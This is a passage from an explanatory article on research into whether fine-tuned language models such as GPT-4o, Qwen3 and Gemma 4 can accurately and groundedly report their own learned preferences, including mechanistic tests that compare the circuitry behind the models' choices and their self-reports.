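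### Preferences that common sense can't supply

A broad tendency like risk-seeking is also easy to guess, so Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 pairings of a character with a type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each pairing. Each weight sets how much the character values one attribute, and a negative weight means the character wants less of it.

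Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.4 = 52. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0, so Macbeth chooses the first. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

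In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The conversations also contained no earlier choices from which the models could have inferred their weights.

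Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling this introspection. They accept that fine-tuning on choices might also have taught the models to state the right weights, which would be a causal bypass. Random weights rule out a lucky guess, but they don't determine which of the two diagrams is right.

A second experiment trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to about 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights. The same kind of training also improved the models' reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained into them. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70.

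The choice training never covered the new characters' preferences, so it can't have taught the models what to say about them. But common sense is again a possible explanation for the models' accuracy. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean will probably use ordinary ideas about cereal, and it can use the same ideas to guess the weights. The extra training may have improved these guesses partly by showing the models how to use the scale. Asking a different model to state the weights would help measure how much of the accuracy comes from shared ideas.

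Some evidence suggests that trained explanations don't simply repeat what the training taught. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was trained to explain. We would expect the opposite if the trained model had only learned to repeat a set of statements. The effect appeared only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour throughout training, so it may not hold for a model that changes a lot.

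### Good choices before good reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, by David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau, looks for the missing causal evidence inside open models. They define introspection as a self-report that is both accurate and grounded, and they use Plunkett's characters because the ground truth is unusually clear. For each character, they compare three lists of five weights:

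- the intended weights, which generated the training choices
- the behavioural weights, estimated from the trained model's own choices
- the reported weights, averaged over 24 self-reports

The correlation between the first two measures how well the model learned to choose. The correlation between the last two, called faithfulness, measures how accurately the model describes its own choices, even where they depart from what the trainers intended. A negative faithfulness score means the reports tend to run opposite to the choices.

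Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All the models learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, which nobody has explained.

They then tuned the training of the 32-billion-parameter model and compared two saved versions, or checkpoints.

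| Training steps | Choices match intended weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The choices improved a little between the checkpoints and the reports improved much more, although the training contained no examples of self-reports. The researchers had picked the training settings partly because they led to accurate reports, so not every model would develop this way. Still, they had two models that made similar choices but differed greatly in how well they described them.

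The early checkpoint's failure also depends on the test. In a single run with written reasoning turned on, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, with no early collapse. The model may have been able to work out its preferences through reasoning, perhaps by considering some example choices, even though it couldn't state them immediately.

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers one after another, starting from either end, and used the changes in choices and reports to find where each checkpoint stored the preferences. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the early checkpoint's did. They suggest that the later checkpoint stores the preferences early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to report them. A transformer runs its layers in order, so a layer that helps write the report can't use information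 that only a later layer supplies.

They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which made good choices but reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, faithfulness stayed around zero or below, so the improvement can't just come from training fewer weights. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, because they controlled where the model could store the preferences.

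### Comparing the machinery behind choices and reports

If the first causal diagram is right, the weights that drive a model's choices should also drive its reports. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters, each for one new character, on top of the two checkpoints. Only the adapters on the late checkpoint reported accurately. The team kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well and gave readable reports, but faithfulness was above 0.9 for one model and below 0.3 for the other.

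For each adapter, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much every component contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. This method turns the adapter up from off to fully on in small steps and attributes the resulting change in output to the components. The researchers then compared the two lists of scores by cosine similarity. If three components scored 3, 1 and 0 for both choices and reports, the similarity would be 1. If they scored 0, 1 and 3 for reports instead, it would be 0.1.

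The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate group, layer 38 was the most important for both choices and reports. In the other group, layer 38 was the most important for reports but layer 49 was for choices, which would explain why the reports did not match the models' preferences.

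These scores are only estimates of cause and effect, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's components by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. In the accurate group, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a true report is caused by the state it describes, because a model that draws on the preference behind its choices and one that recites a separately learned description could produce identical transcripts. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison could in principle distinguish the two, even if the reports were in a language no researcher could read. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded.

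### How far does this evidence go?

The similarity scores differ between the two groups on average, but they can't reliably show which group a particular model belongs to. The standard deviations were 0.26 in the accurate group and 0.10 in the other, so the scores overlap. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

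The 32 pairs are also less independent than they look, because all the accurate models share one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones share another, which had only a third as much training. The difference in similarity might come from something else that changed between 1,000 and 3,000 steps. A comparison of 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. In it, Atkinson and colleagues found what they call a "sign of life", a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and report accuracy, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

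The measured difference between the groups depends on how many steps the attribution method uses. It was only 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three steps, and settled near its final value with four or more. Dropping the selection rules had less effect, and the difference was 0.21 in ten randomly chosen pairs.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the search for the preferences' location in Gemma 4. Accurate reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter version, and the preferences were again in earlier layers. In Qwen, the reports had lagged behind the choices and then caught up, but in Gemma 4 they either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the delay isn't a general feature of how models learn about themselves.

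All of this concerns simple preferences over five attributes, which the researchers put into the model. It is much harder to say what mechanism a report of confusion or distress should share with behaviour, because there is no agreed behaviour to compare it with.

The choice and the report could also share machinery without the model monitoring itself. The prompts asked the model to imagine being a character, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. The model might have stored the fact that Samsa hates noise and used it both to choose a machine and to state the weights. The report would then depend on the same information as the choice, as the first diagram requires. But the model wouldn't need to represent that this information was guiding its own decision, as Lindsey's metacognitive criterion requires. A useful next experiment would give the model a second source of Samsa's tastes,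 such as a letter in the prompt that contradicts the training, and test whether its report follows whichever source determines its choice.
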